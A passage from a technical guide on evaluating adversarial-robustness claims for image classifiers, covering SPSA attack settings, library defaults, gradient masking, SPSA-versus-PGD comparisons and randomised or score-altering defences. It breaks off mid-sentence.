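Every attack in the table had the same maximum number of steps, so larger batches also allowed more total computation. In a second comparison, the team gave the smaller batches extra steps to equalise the number of evaluations. Attacks with large batches then took longer to fool their first images but eventually found adversarial examples more reliably. Large batches therefore suit an evaluator who cares about final accuracy, while small ones might suit someone who pays for each query.

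The number of samples SPSA needs depends heavily on image size, so a count that works on CIFAR-10 may be far too low for ImageNet. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA cut accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% after 2,048 evaluations, and all three attacks reduced it to 0% with fewer than 32,768.

The evaluator can check the sample count on the defence itself by estimating the gradient twice at the same point with independent random directions. For a smooth loss, the cosine between the two estimates is about

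$$\frac{1}{1 + (D-1)/n},$$

the square of the cosine between one estimate and the true gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.04 with 128 directions and 0.73 with 8,192. If the measured value is far below the formula, the defence is adding noise of its own, perhaps through random choices at test time, and the attack needs more samples than the image size alone would suggest.

### Step size, number of steps and starting points

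The attack must be able to reach every point within the budget. A pixel that starts at one edge may need to move $2\varepsilon$, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) applies this rule to PGD, with 50 steps of $2\varepsilon/50$ each. For a budget of 8/255 and an Adam learning rate of 0.01, the rule requires at least seven steps.

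SPSA usually needs several times more steps, because Adam slows down when its gradient estimates are noisy. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's typical size, and noise makes the average small relative to that size. If a pixel's estimates are pure noise, its typical move settles at about 23% of the learning rate, and successive moves partly cancel.

A learning rate that is too low leaves most pixels well inside the budget at the end of the run. One that is too high makes the margin jump up and down without settling. If the margin is still falling steadily at the last step, the attack has too few steps. Plotting the margin against the step number for ten or twenty images on which the attack failed will reveal most of these problems.

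Jumping margins can also hide successes if the program returns only the final image, because the attack may have found an adversarial example and then moved away from it. For this reason, the documentation in CleverHans' *attacks module* says that stopping as soon as the loss falls below zero raises the success rate. Uesato and colleagues' threshold of −5 can still miss successes, because an image could reach −2, rise back above zero and never get to −5. The evaluator can keep the stricter threshold but should save the image with the lowest margin found so far.

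Restarting from several random points multiplies the number of model queries, so it makes sense to raise the sample count and the number of steps first, then restart only on the images the attack hasn't broken. If each restart still breaks new images, the search depends on luck and one start isn't enough.

### How many images, and at what cost

Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 images to test most defences. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 10 percentage points with 100.

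If the computing budget is limited, a strong attack on 100 images is more informative than an attack on 1,000 images with a tenth of the computation per image, because testing more images does not reduce obscurity. The evaluator should pick the images at random before running any attack, and should say whether the reported accuracy includes images that the model misclassified before the attack.

The number of evaluations in the 2018 attack depends on what its batch size of 8,192 refers to. In the paper's algorithm, it is the number of random directions, which gives 16,384 evaluations per step and up to 1,638,400 per image. But CleverHans defines the batch size as the number of inputs evaluated for each update. By that definition, the attack used 4,096 directions per step and at most 819,200 evaluations per image, and the cosine between the estimated and true gradients on a CIFAR-10 image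 falls from 0.85 to 0.76. The paper's appendix describes the batch size as the number of finite-difference estimates, which supports the larger figure, but the smaller one is also possible because the CleverHans code came from the same team.

Suppose a computer evaluates 10,000 images per second. By the larger count, an image that withstands all 100 steps takes 164 seconds. On a weak model where every attack finishes within ten steps, 1,000 images take at most four and a half hours. On the adversarially trained network that kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, the 510 surviving images alone would take 23 hours. The test is therefore slowest on the models that look most robust. This tempts evaluators to cut it short on those models, even though they need thorough testing.

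*Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* reports a reasonable compromise for SPSA tests limited by the computation the attack needs: 100 steps, 2,048 samples and 1,000 random images from each data set. The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. Their images are small, so 2,048 samples give a much better gradient estimate than they would on ImageNet.

### What the libraries do by default

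Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because people have tuned those settings only on existing defences. Some libraries' default SPSA settings are too weak even against an undefended model.

The worst case is Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch. Its SPSA attack takes one step with 128 random directions, or 256 evaluations per image. The 2018 attack could use 6,400 times as many samples in total, or 3,200 times as many evaluations by CleverHans's count.

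The single step is an even greater limitation than the sample count. Adam's first step moves each pixel by the learning rate, here 0.01, and the attack starts from the unchanged image, so no pixel can move by more than 0.01 (2.55/255), whatever budget the user sets. That is less than a third of a nominal budget of 8/255. The gradient estimate is also so noisy that many pixels move in the wrong direction. If the loss on a CIFAR-10 image were linear with derivatives of equal size, the attack would lower the margin by about 5% as much as a full-budget step along the true gradient.

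The library's documentation gives a default budget of 8/255, but the code sets it to 0.3, nearly ten times as large. With one step, the discrepancy has no effect because both values exceed 0.01. With more steps, the attack may make changes far outside the intended budget and report successes that don't count.

In ARES, another attack library, the SPSA attack fails with its default settings. The default number of samples per draw is 1, which the code rounds down to a multiple of 10, giving zero, and the attack stops with an error. Setting the value to 10 avoids the error, but the parameter for the number of iterations limits the total number of samples, so its default of 20 lets the attack take only two steps. Running 100 steps of 8,192 samples would require setting that parameter to 819,200.

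ARES has a more serious flaw that larger numbers can't fix. At every step, it places its probes around the original image instead of the current one, so it keeps estimating the same gradient. Further steps average out the noise, but the attack cannot respond to how the loss changes as the image moves. A model that masks its gradient only very close to the original image could therefore mislead the attack. The attack starts from a random point, but it never estimates the gradient there. Adding the current perturbation to the image before adding the probes fixes this.

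CleverHans is the safest of the three, mainly because it has no default number of steps, so the user must choose one. Its default of 128 samples is still low. According to its documentation, these are evaluated inputs, so they cover only 64 directions. To use 8,192 samples on a graphics card that holds 128 images, the user can keep the batch at 128 and set the number of batches per update to 64.

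A GitHub user pointed out in *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly* that the CleverHans code multiplies its gradient estimate by the probe size, which makes the estimate 100 times too small at the default of 0.01. The error is harmless with Adam, whose steps don't depend on the scale of the gradient, but replacing Adam with plain gradient steps would make the steps 100 times too short.

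| Attack | Samples per step | Steps | Maximum evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, main experiments | 8,192 | 100 | 819,200 or 1,638,400 |
| *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 by CleverHans's count |
| CleverHans, default | 128 | Chosen by the user | 128 per step |
| ARES, default with the error avoided | 10 | 2 | About 40 for the gradients |
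| Torchattacks, default | 128 | 1 | 256 |

A paper that reports only "SPSA" and the name of a library could be describing an attack that does almost nothing. Readers need to know the settings before they can count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

### Running the test

A positive control is a vulnerable model attacked with the same settings to test whether the attack can find a weakness. The obvious choice is the defence's own classifier with the defence removed, tested on the same images with the same budget. Its accuracy should fall to nearly zero. In the ResNet-50 trial, an attack with 256 samples would have failed this check, and the default attack in Torchattacks would probably fail it too.

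An undefended classifier usually has a fairly smooth loss, however, so it doesn't test whether the probe is wide enough to get past masking. A second control should hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. JPEG compression in front of an ordinary classifier is a good candidate, since SPSA is known to reduce its accuracy to 0%. For a defence that quantises its input, the evaluator could put a similar quantiser in front of an ordinary classifier, after confirming with BPDA that the combination is vulnerable. If the attack fails on either control, its failure on the defence isn't evidence of robustness.

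The following procedure puts the pieces together.

1. Wrap the complete defence, with pixel values from 0 to 1 as input and raw scores as output. Choose the images and fix the budget.
2. Search for a probe size and learning rate on a separate set of a few dozen images, using the defended model. Check for zero differences and look at the margin curves.
3. Run the attack on both positive controls. If their accuracy stays well above zero, raise the sample count and the number of steps, or change the probe size, until it doesn't.
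4. Attack the defence with the settings that passed. Keep the lowest-margin image from each run and check separately that it is within the budget and that the defence misclassifies it.
5. Double the sample count and the number of steps, and attack the surviving images again. Repeat until two successive doublings each break no more than about 1% of the original set of images.
6. Restart the attack from new random points on the remaining images.
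7. Plot accuracy against the number of evaluations per image, with the median margin of the surviving images on a second curve.

Each round of step 5 can use four times as many evaluations per image as the one before. Starting with 512 directions and 25 steps, the first round needs at most 25,600 evaluations per image. After three doublings, the attack uses 4,096 directions and 200 steps and needs at most 1,638,400, which matches the larger estimate for the 2018 attack. The maximum for all four rounds together is only about a third higher than for the last round alone.

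A flat accuracy curve can be misleading if the attack is still too weak to succeed on most images. In the ResNet-50 trial, doubling ZOO's batch size from 256 to 512 lowered accuracy only from 72% to 69%. On 100 images, that could easily look like a plateau, but accuracy was 10% at a batch size of 8,192. The positive controls and the plot of margins guard against this error. If the median margin is still falling while accuracy stays level, the attack is making progress and needs more computation.

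The write-up should list every setting another evaluator would need to repeat the attack. For a CIFAR-10 test, it might read: "SPSA on 1,000 random test images; budget 8/255; margin loss on logits; probe size 0.01 and Adam learning rate 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1; 4,096 directions (8,192 evaluations) per step; up to 200 steps; one random start, then four restarts on surviving images; lowest-margin image kept." The write-up should also give the library and its version, any changes to the library's code, the accuracy of both controls and the curve from step 7.

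## Reading the result by comparing SPSA with a gradient-based attack

Accuracy under SPSA means little until the evaluator compares it with accuracy under a good gradient-based attack on the same images with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse both on average and image by image, so there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If SPSA does better than the gradient-based attack, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

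### Why a win counts for more than a loss

If SPSA beats PGD, it has found adversarial examples that PGD missed. These are real errors by the model, however weak SPSA is as an attack. If SPSA does worse than PGD, there are several possible explanations. The gradients may be informative, which gives PGD an advantage. SPSA may have used too few samples or too small a probe, or the defence may have misled both attacks.

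An SPSA attack's failure to beat PGD is better evidence against gradient masking when the SPSA attack is strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a defence masks its gradients. A strong SPSA attack would beat PGD on 90% of defences that mask their gradients and on 2% of those that don't, because PGD is sometimes badly tuned. If it fails to beat PGD, the probability of masking falls to about 9%. A weak SPSA attack would beat PGD on only 10% of the masking defences and the same 2% of the others. If it fails, the probability falls only to 48%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. If the weak attack does beat PGD, however, the probability rises to 83%.

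If SPSA outperforms PGD, the evaluator should rerun PGD with more steps, more restarts and the margin loss. If PGD then matches SPSA, its original settings were the problem.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend looking at the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded, to see whether they have anything in common. They might all belong to one class. One ballot classifier's gradient, for example, vanished on marked bubbles.

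### Sorting the images by which attack succeeded

Average accuracy can hide the most important images. The table shows two hypothetical models, each attacked on 1,000 images it had classified correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeeded | 396 | 280 |
| Only PGD succeeded | 54 | 170 |
| Only SPSA succeeded | 4 | 120 |
| Neither succeeded | 546 | 430 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 55.0% | 55.0% |
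| Accuracy under SPSA | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy against both attacks combined | 54.6% | 43.0% |

PGD's success rate is five points higher than SPSA's on both models, so the averages alone would make the models look the same. On model A, SPSA breaks almost no images that PGD didn't. On model B, it breaks 120 of the 550 images that PGD failed on, so for some reason PGD is missing adversarial examples for more than a fifth of those images.

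The combined accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ images, the combined accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_{a} f(a(x)).$$

The minimum across attacks has to be taken for each example before averaging over examples. Averaging first and then taking the lowest result gives the accuracy under the single best attack, which is 55% for both models.

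Without the image-by-image results, a reader can only work out a range for the combined accuracy. SPSA broke 400 images and PGD failed on 550, so the number that only SPSA broke could be anything from 0 to 400, and the combined accuracy could be anything from 15% to 55%. An evaluator who has run both attacks already has the image-by-image results and should report them.

Carlini and colleagues don't say how many images count as "very few". One practical way to judge this is to run PGD again from new random starting points. If the second run breaks five new images, luck in the search may explain four images that only SPSA broke, but it is not a good explanation for 120.

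The table also helps to show whether SPSA was strong enough for its failures to be evidence of robustness. On model A, SPSA broke 396 of the 450 images that PGD broke, or 88%. This hit rate measures how often SPSA finds an adversarial example when one certainly exists. If the hit rate is only 30%, SPSA's failure on images that neither attack broke is weak evidence that those images have no adversarial examples. When a paper gives only averages, dividing SPSA's successes by PGD's gives the highest possible hit rate. The measure is imperfect because images on which masking defeats PGD may be easier or harder for SPSA than those PGD can break.

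### How many images the comparison needs

Suppose SPSA alone breaks none of 100 randomly chosen images. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 2.95%. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3% at 95% confidence. For larger samples, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

The limit is looser for the images that PGD can't break, which are the ones that matter. If PGD broke half of the 100 images, only 50 were left on which SPSA could have improved on PGD. If SPSA broke none of those 50, its true success rate on such images could still be nearly 6%.

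A small lead for SPSA needs the same caution. If, out of 100 images, SPSA breaks five that PGD misses and PGD breaks two that SPSA misses, SPSA leads by three percentage points. If each of those seven disagreements were a coin toss, at least five would favour SPSA 23% of the time. The lead is therefore poor evidence that SPSA is the stronger attack on this model, though the five images still lower the measured robust accuracy.

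Putting the averages, the image counts and the hit rate together gives four main readings.

| Result | Reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA wins clearly on average | Strong evidence of masking, unless PGD was badly tuned | Improve PGD and report the combined accuracy |
| SPSA loses on average but alone breaks many images | Probable masking on those images | Examine them and report the combined accuracy |
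| SPSA alone breaks almost none and has a high hit rate | Some evidence against masking | Try attacks that work differently |
| SPSA alone breaks almost none and has a low hit rate | No conclusion | Strengthen SPSA and repeat the test |

### A semi-supervised model on which both attacks fell short

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) made this comparison carefully in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, which extended adversarial training to images without labels. An ordinary classifier first guesses a label for each image, and adversarial training then treats the guess as correct. Their best network, trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and 200,000 unlabelled images from the web, classified 86.46% of unperturbed test images correctly.

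With a budget of 8/255, the network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and 64.9% under SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 iterations. The gap is similar to that of the adversarially trained network of 2018, which kept 47% and 51%. SPSA's hit rate was at most 85%, so the attack was strong enough for its failures to be some evidence of robustness.

They also plotted the final margin under SPSA against the final margin under PGD, with one point for each image. Most points lay close to the diagonal, so the two attacks had found perturbations of similar strength. SPSA did better on relatively few images. The attacks appear to differ on images with very negative margins only because SPSA stopped once the margin fell below −3.

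In the 2019 paper, Uesato and colleagues took this as further evidence that masking did not explain the network's robustness. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples, since a stronger gradient-based attack, MultiTargeted, lowered accuracy to 56.3%. Ordinary PGD tries to raise the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest. MultiTargeted runs a separate attack towards each class, again with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and keeps the best result.

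To find out why PGD had missed these images, the team plotted the loss around four of them. The surface was smooth, but over a large part of the allowed region it sloped away from the adversarial example, so PGD moved in the wrong direction. SPSA would probably do the same, because its finite probes measure the same broad slope.

The team also restarted PGD from different starting points. The final losses were almost equal on randomly chosen images but varied widely on some of the images that only MultiTargeted had broken. The team considered this evidence of gradient masking on those images. PGD can therefore be ahead by 3.8 points on average even when gradients are masked on a few images.

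### Published defences on which SPSA only drew level

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows how a weak SPSA attack can miss a much larger problem. The preprint, which still contains drafting notes, tries to measure how strongly a model masks its gradients, not just whether it does. Gomes tested 14 networks with simple training methods or no defence, and 11 published defences, all on CIFAR-10. The SPSA attack used 256 samples and 15 iterations.

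The table shows accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255 for six of the 25 models. The last column gives one of the proposed measures of masking.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained on FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
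| Trained on PGD images, ε = 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

Of the 11 published defences, only Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, both variants of adversarial training, showed signs of masking. Their accuracy was more than 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, a far larger drop than for the other nine. Adversarial Interpolation also kept 4% accuracy under PGD with an unlimited budget, when it should have kept none.

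Comparing SPSA with PGD would not have settled whether the defences were robust. SPSA beat PGD by only half a point on each defence, and it lost to PGD on both at a budget of 16/255. The SPSA figures are all whole numbers and the others are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that SPSA was run on about 100 images and the other attacks on about 200. With so few images, a half-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Yet AutoAttack showed that PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least a third of the images on Adversarial Interpolation. Gomes's figures don't show which of AutoAttack's four attacks found them.

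The SPSA attack was too weak. One undefended network kept 12% accuracy under SPSA but 0% under PGD, so SPSA failed even the positive control. The tie was still a small hint, because SPSA had been 2.5 to 12.5 points weaker than PGD on the other nine published defences. An evaluator should be suspicious of PGD when a weak attack suddenly matches it.

The network trained on FGSM images shows that masking may defeat one gradient-based attack and not another. FGSM failed badly on it, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, slightly lower than SPSA did. The evaluator should therefore compare SPSA with the strongest gradient-based attack available. Comparing it with FGSM alone would reveal the masking, but not that PGD already gives the network's correct accuracy under attack.

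Gomes judged two of the proposed measures the most successful. Both are much cheaper than a gradient-free attack:

- FGSM–PGD cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation that FGSM finds and the one that ten steps of PGD find. A low value means that the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the perturbations after successive steps of PGD. A low value means that the attack keeps having to change course.

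The nine published defences without signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on the first measure and between 0.53 and 0.67 on the second. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter scored lower than all nine on both measures, with less than 0.5 on the first and about 0.3 on the second.

However, an evaluator can't interpret a low score on its own, because the measures separate robust models from masking ones but can't tell masking models from ordinary ones. The undefended WideResNet scored 0.07 on the first measure, the same as the network trained on FGSM images, even though PGD broke it completely. Gomes also warns that scores depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust model as a reference. The validation is partly circular too, because Gomes judged the measures by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, and the first measure itself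 compares FGSM with PGD.

### Kernel machines: a clear positive and a weak clearance

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA both to accuse one type of model and to clear several others. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from training. Yadav and colleagues found that such models often lose accuracy more slowly than neural networks as the budget grows, even without adversarial training. This would be an important result if it were true, so they checked for masking.

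They also tested random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with many randomly chosen functions of the input. The table compares one that approximates the Laplace kernel with 50,000 random features and a support vector machine that uses the kernel directly. The figures are accuracy in per cent on KMNIST, a data set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Budget | Random features, PGD | Random features, SPSA | Support vector machine, PGD | Support vector machine, SPSA |
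|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43 | 89.43 | 90.54 | 90.54 |
| 1/255 | 87.22 | 77.11 | 89.87 | 90.27 |
| 4/255 | 85.84 | 56.25 | 87.34 | 89.43 |
| 8/255 | 84.62 | 30.12 | 82.89 | 88.32 |
| 20/255 | 81.08 | 8.55 | 60.43 | 83.66 |
| 40/255 | 71.15 | 8.07 | 11.37 | 69.24 |

SPSA reduces the random-feature classifier's accuracy more than PGD does at every non-zero budget, with a gap of 54.5 points at 8/255. PGD alone would have made the model look highly robust. SPSA used only 16 random directions per step, so a stronger attack might reduce accuracy to well below 30%.

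Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random features, each of which is a wave across the input space. A wave's slope grows with its frequency, but its height stays bounded. The Laplace kernel's frequencies come from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. A few very fast waves can therefore dominate the gradient while hardly changing the class scores, and SPSA can average them out, as it did with the sine ripple. Their explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have not fully characterised the effect.

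Every model they tested except the Laplace random-feature classifiers did better under SPSA than under PGD, and they concluded that this confirmed the absence of gradient masking. The support vector machine's results show why that conclusion is too strong. At 40/255, PGD turned 79% of all images from correct to incorrect, while SPSA did so for only 21%. SPSA therefore succeeded on at most 27% of the images that PGD had shown to be vulnerable. This 58-point gap is mainly evidence that SPSA was weak.

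The sample count explains much of this. A KMNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With 16 random directions, the expected cosine between SPSA's estimate and the true gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 783/16}} \approx 0.14.$$

For kernel logistic regression they used 32 directions, which raises the cosine to about 0.20. With 8,192 directions it would be 0.96.

The step size weakens the attack further. Suppose the loss is linear, all its derivatives are equal in size, and every step moves each pixel up or down by the reported step size, a tenth of the budget. With 16 directions, about 56% of the pixels move the right way at each step and the other 44% move back from the edge of the budget, so even a very long attack settles at about 63% of PGD's effect. Steps of a hundredth of the budget would raise this to about 96%, but the attack would need many more of them.

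The real attack did worse than this estimate. SPSA with a budget of 40/255 left the support vector machine with 69% accuracy, about the same as PGD does with 16/255. A defence could therefore make PGD much less effective before SPSA overtook it on average. The test rules out masking as severe as that of the random-feature classifier, which acts as an accidental positive control, but it can't rule out milder masking.

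The test has two other limitations. Yadav and colleagues compare average accuracies, which don't show how many images only SPSA broke. They also use the cross-entropy loss for every attack, so a problem with that loss would affect both SPSA and PGD.

There are better reasons to think that most of these models don't mask their gradients. Yadav and colleagues expect kernel machines to have smooth loss surfaces, on which gradient-based attacks should work well. PGD also reduced the support vector machine's accuracy to 0.91% at a budget of 55/255, so that model's gradients are useful to an attacker.

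The most surprising result needs a stronger test. Kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. The table comparing SPSA with PGD for the kernel model in the ten-class setting covers two other data sets but not KMNIST. KMNIST images have only 784 pixels, so an evaluator could estimate the gradient one pixel at a time with finite differences, which would take 1,568 evaluations per step. Running this attack on a few hundred images, with several probe sizes and the margin loss, would be a much stronger test than SPSA with 32 random directions.

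## When gradient-free attacks are misled as well

SPSA did poorly on the kernel machines largely because it used so few samples, so more computation would have helped. On some other defences, more computation helps very little, or far too much of it is needed. The attack then fails even though the model still has adversarial examples, as PGD does on a model with masked gradients. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that randomised models were the most common kind of model to defeat the gradient-free attacks of the time.

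### Random models and noisy differences

SPSA estimates a slope by dividing the difference in loss between two nearby inputs by the small distance between them. If a model makes random choices each time it runs, the two losses differ even when the change in input has no effect, and dividing by a small distance magnifies that difference.

Suppose the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to every loss value, and the probe size δ is 0.01. The difference between two values then has noise of 0.1 × √2, and dividing by 2δ gives an error in the slope of

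$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{2\delta} = \frac{0.141}{0.02} \approx 7.$$

If the gradient has a norm of 1, the true slope along a random direction is typically about 1. This norm is realistic, since the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 1.8 implies roughly the same value. Squaring the slope and the noise gives the noise about 50 times the power of the signal.

Write $R$ for this ratio of noise power to signal power, $\sigma^2 / (2\delta^2\|g\|^2)$. The cosine between SPSA's estimate and the true gradient becomes approximately

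$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1+R)\,D/n}}.$$

With 8,192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine falls from 0.85 to 0.22. The attack would need 51 times as many directions to get back to 0.85, which means about 836,000 evaluations per step.

An evaluator could instead run the model several times at each probe point and average the results, but drawing new directions is slightly more efficient. Ten runs per point reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of 8.5, while ten times as many directions reduce it by a factor of 10 with the same number of model runs.

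A larger probe is cheaper, because the noise power falls with the square of the probe size.

| Probe size | Noise power relative to signal | Cosine with 8,192 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Any, with the same noise in both measurements | 0 | 0.85 |

A probe of 0.03 is sensible because it is close to the usual 8/255 budget, but 0.1 is about three times that budget and probably too wide.

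The best remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is available to an evaluator who has the code: reset the random seed so that both measurements in a pair use the same random draw. Noise added to the scores then cancels in the subtraction. If the defence resizes images at random, both measurements use the same resizing, and their difference gives the slope of the loss for that resizing. The slopes still vary between draws, but the probe size no longer magnifies the variation.

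Most implementations draw separate noise for each image in a batch. The evaluator should therefore run all the positive probes as one batch, reset the seed, and run all the negative probes as a second batch in the same order. Each step of the attack needs a new seed, because with one seed throughout, the attack would fit a single draw of the noise, as the original attack on random resizing fit its 21 patterns. The evaluator must then run the final images through the defence with fresh randomness.

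Random logit scaling shows how much sharing a seed between measurements can matter. This defence multiplies all the class scores by a random factor. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tested a version with factors between 0.5 and 10 in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But when the two measurements use different random factors, a margin of 1.8 has noise of about 4.9, which gives an error of about 350 in each slope at a probe size of 0.01. When both use the same factor, the attack gets the true difference multiplied by that factor.

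Javeri and colleagues' experiments also suggest that noise hurts attacks that estimate gradients more than attacks that search at random. They limited every attack to 1,000 queries per image and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. The noise cut the success rate of Bandit, which estimates gradients from finite differences, from 98% to 41%. It cut the success rate of Square Attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that lower the loss, only from 99% to 81%.

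An evaluator can easily check for this symptom by running the defence 100 times on one image and computing the standard deviation of the margin. If it is much larger than the typical difference between two probes, SPSA is mostly measuring noise. The two-estimate check from the section on settings would also reveal the problem. In the example above, two independent estimates would have a cosine of about 0.05 instead of the expected 0.73.

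### Averaging gradients over the randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method that broke random resizing, estimates the gradient of the average loss over the defence's random draws $r$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(x; r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(x; r_i).$$

EOT usually relies on backpropagation, which doesn't divide by a probe size. Noise added to the scores has a derivative of zero with respect to the pixels, so it doesn't affect the gradient of the margin. PGD may therefore work well on a noisy model that defeats SPSA. SPSA with a new random draw for each pair of probes estimates the same average gradient, but with more error.

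Averaging over random draws can also weaken an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that it can make attacks based on EOT ineffective against randomised image purifiers. If brightening a pixel would help the attack on half the draws and darkening it would help on the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is about zero. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the most vulnerable draws instead.

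An attack that succeeds on only some of the draws may be enough if the attacker can try repeatedly. If a model classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A model that is right 95% of the time on an image has a 36% chance of classifying it correctly in all of 20 submissions. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They demonstrated it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With repeated submissions, its accuracy fell below that of a version that used the same noise every time, even at 100 copies per vote. Robust accuracy for a randomised defence therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts allowed.

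Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness hinders evaluators because they can no longer use black-box attacks to check for gradient masking. They cite an earlier benchmark for the claim that randomness weakens such attacks, while their own comparison of random and fixed defences used PGD. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a version with the randomness fixed. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask evaluators, in their checklist, to confirm that attacks succeed when the randomness is fixed to one value.

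The comparison of fixed and random noise covered three defences. For randomised smoothing, fixing the noise made no difference to accuracy under attack once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. A defence based on an energy model, which moves a noisy image towards more probable ones, also performed almost identically with fixed and random noise. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, did worse when the noise was fixed. It kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern.

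Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, because 67% is about three quarters of 88%. But the 21-point drop is large, and three alternating patterns were enough to restore the full 88%. An attacker could easily average over three known patterns, so the changing noise probably disrupted the attack more than it protected the images. The 67% may also overstate how robust the denoising is, since PGD may have had other difficulties with it.

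A fixed version also allows a brute-force search. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six random directions in the space of images and test a grid of points along them, then run PGD within the same small space. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that passes on only the largest activations and was already known to mask its gradients. The grid found 95% of the images that any of their searches showed to be vulnerable, while PGD found 63% from one start and 91% from 20. On an undefended model, PGD found 92% from one start and all of them from ten. The test can expose gradients that mislead the attack, but it doesn't measure robustness in the full space, which has thousands of dimensions.

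### Outputs with nothing to subtract

Rounding the scores can leave SPSA with no difference to measure. For the same image, with a margin of 1.8 and a gradient norm of 1, suppose the attacker sees the margin only to one decimal place. A probe then has to change the margin by 0.05 to change the reported value. With a probe size of 0.01, the typical change is 0.01, and fewer than one pair in a million would show a difference, compared with about one in ten at a probe size of 0.03.

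If the defence returns only a label, a probe gives information only when it changes that label. In the earlier example, the attacker needed the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, to bring the margin from 1.8 to zero. A probe of 0.01 is too small to do that in any direction, so every difference is zero and taking more samples doesn't help.

The evaluator can detect this failure, as with saturated outputs, by measuring the share of probe pairs with exactly equal losses. The usual remedy is to read the scores inside the model before the defence rounds or discards them. A white-box threat model allows this, and the evaluator can still check that each final image fools the complete defence. Some defences have no hidden scores because they take a vote among several labels. The share of votes for the correct class can then serve as a score, but it changes in steps of one vote, so the probe must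 be wide.

If even that isn't possible, the evaluator needs an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. Carlini and colleagues think defences are less likely to block this kind of attack by accident.

### Scores altered to mislead queries

Some defences deliberately return false scores. Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense does not modify the classifier. It keeps the predicted label but changes the reported probabilities, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a poor direction.

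Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker wants to shrink, and let $\tilde f$ be the same gap computed from the altered probabilities $\tilde y$. The defence looks for

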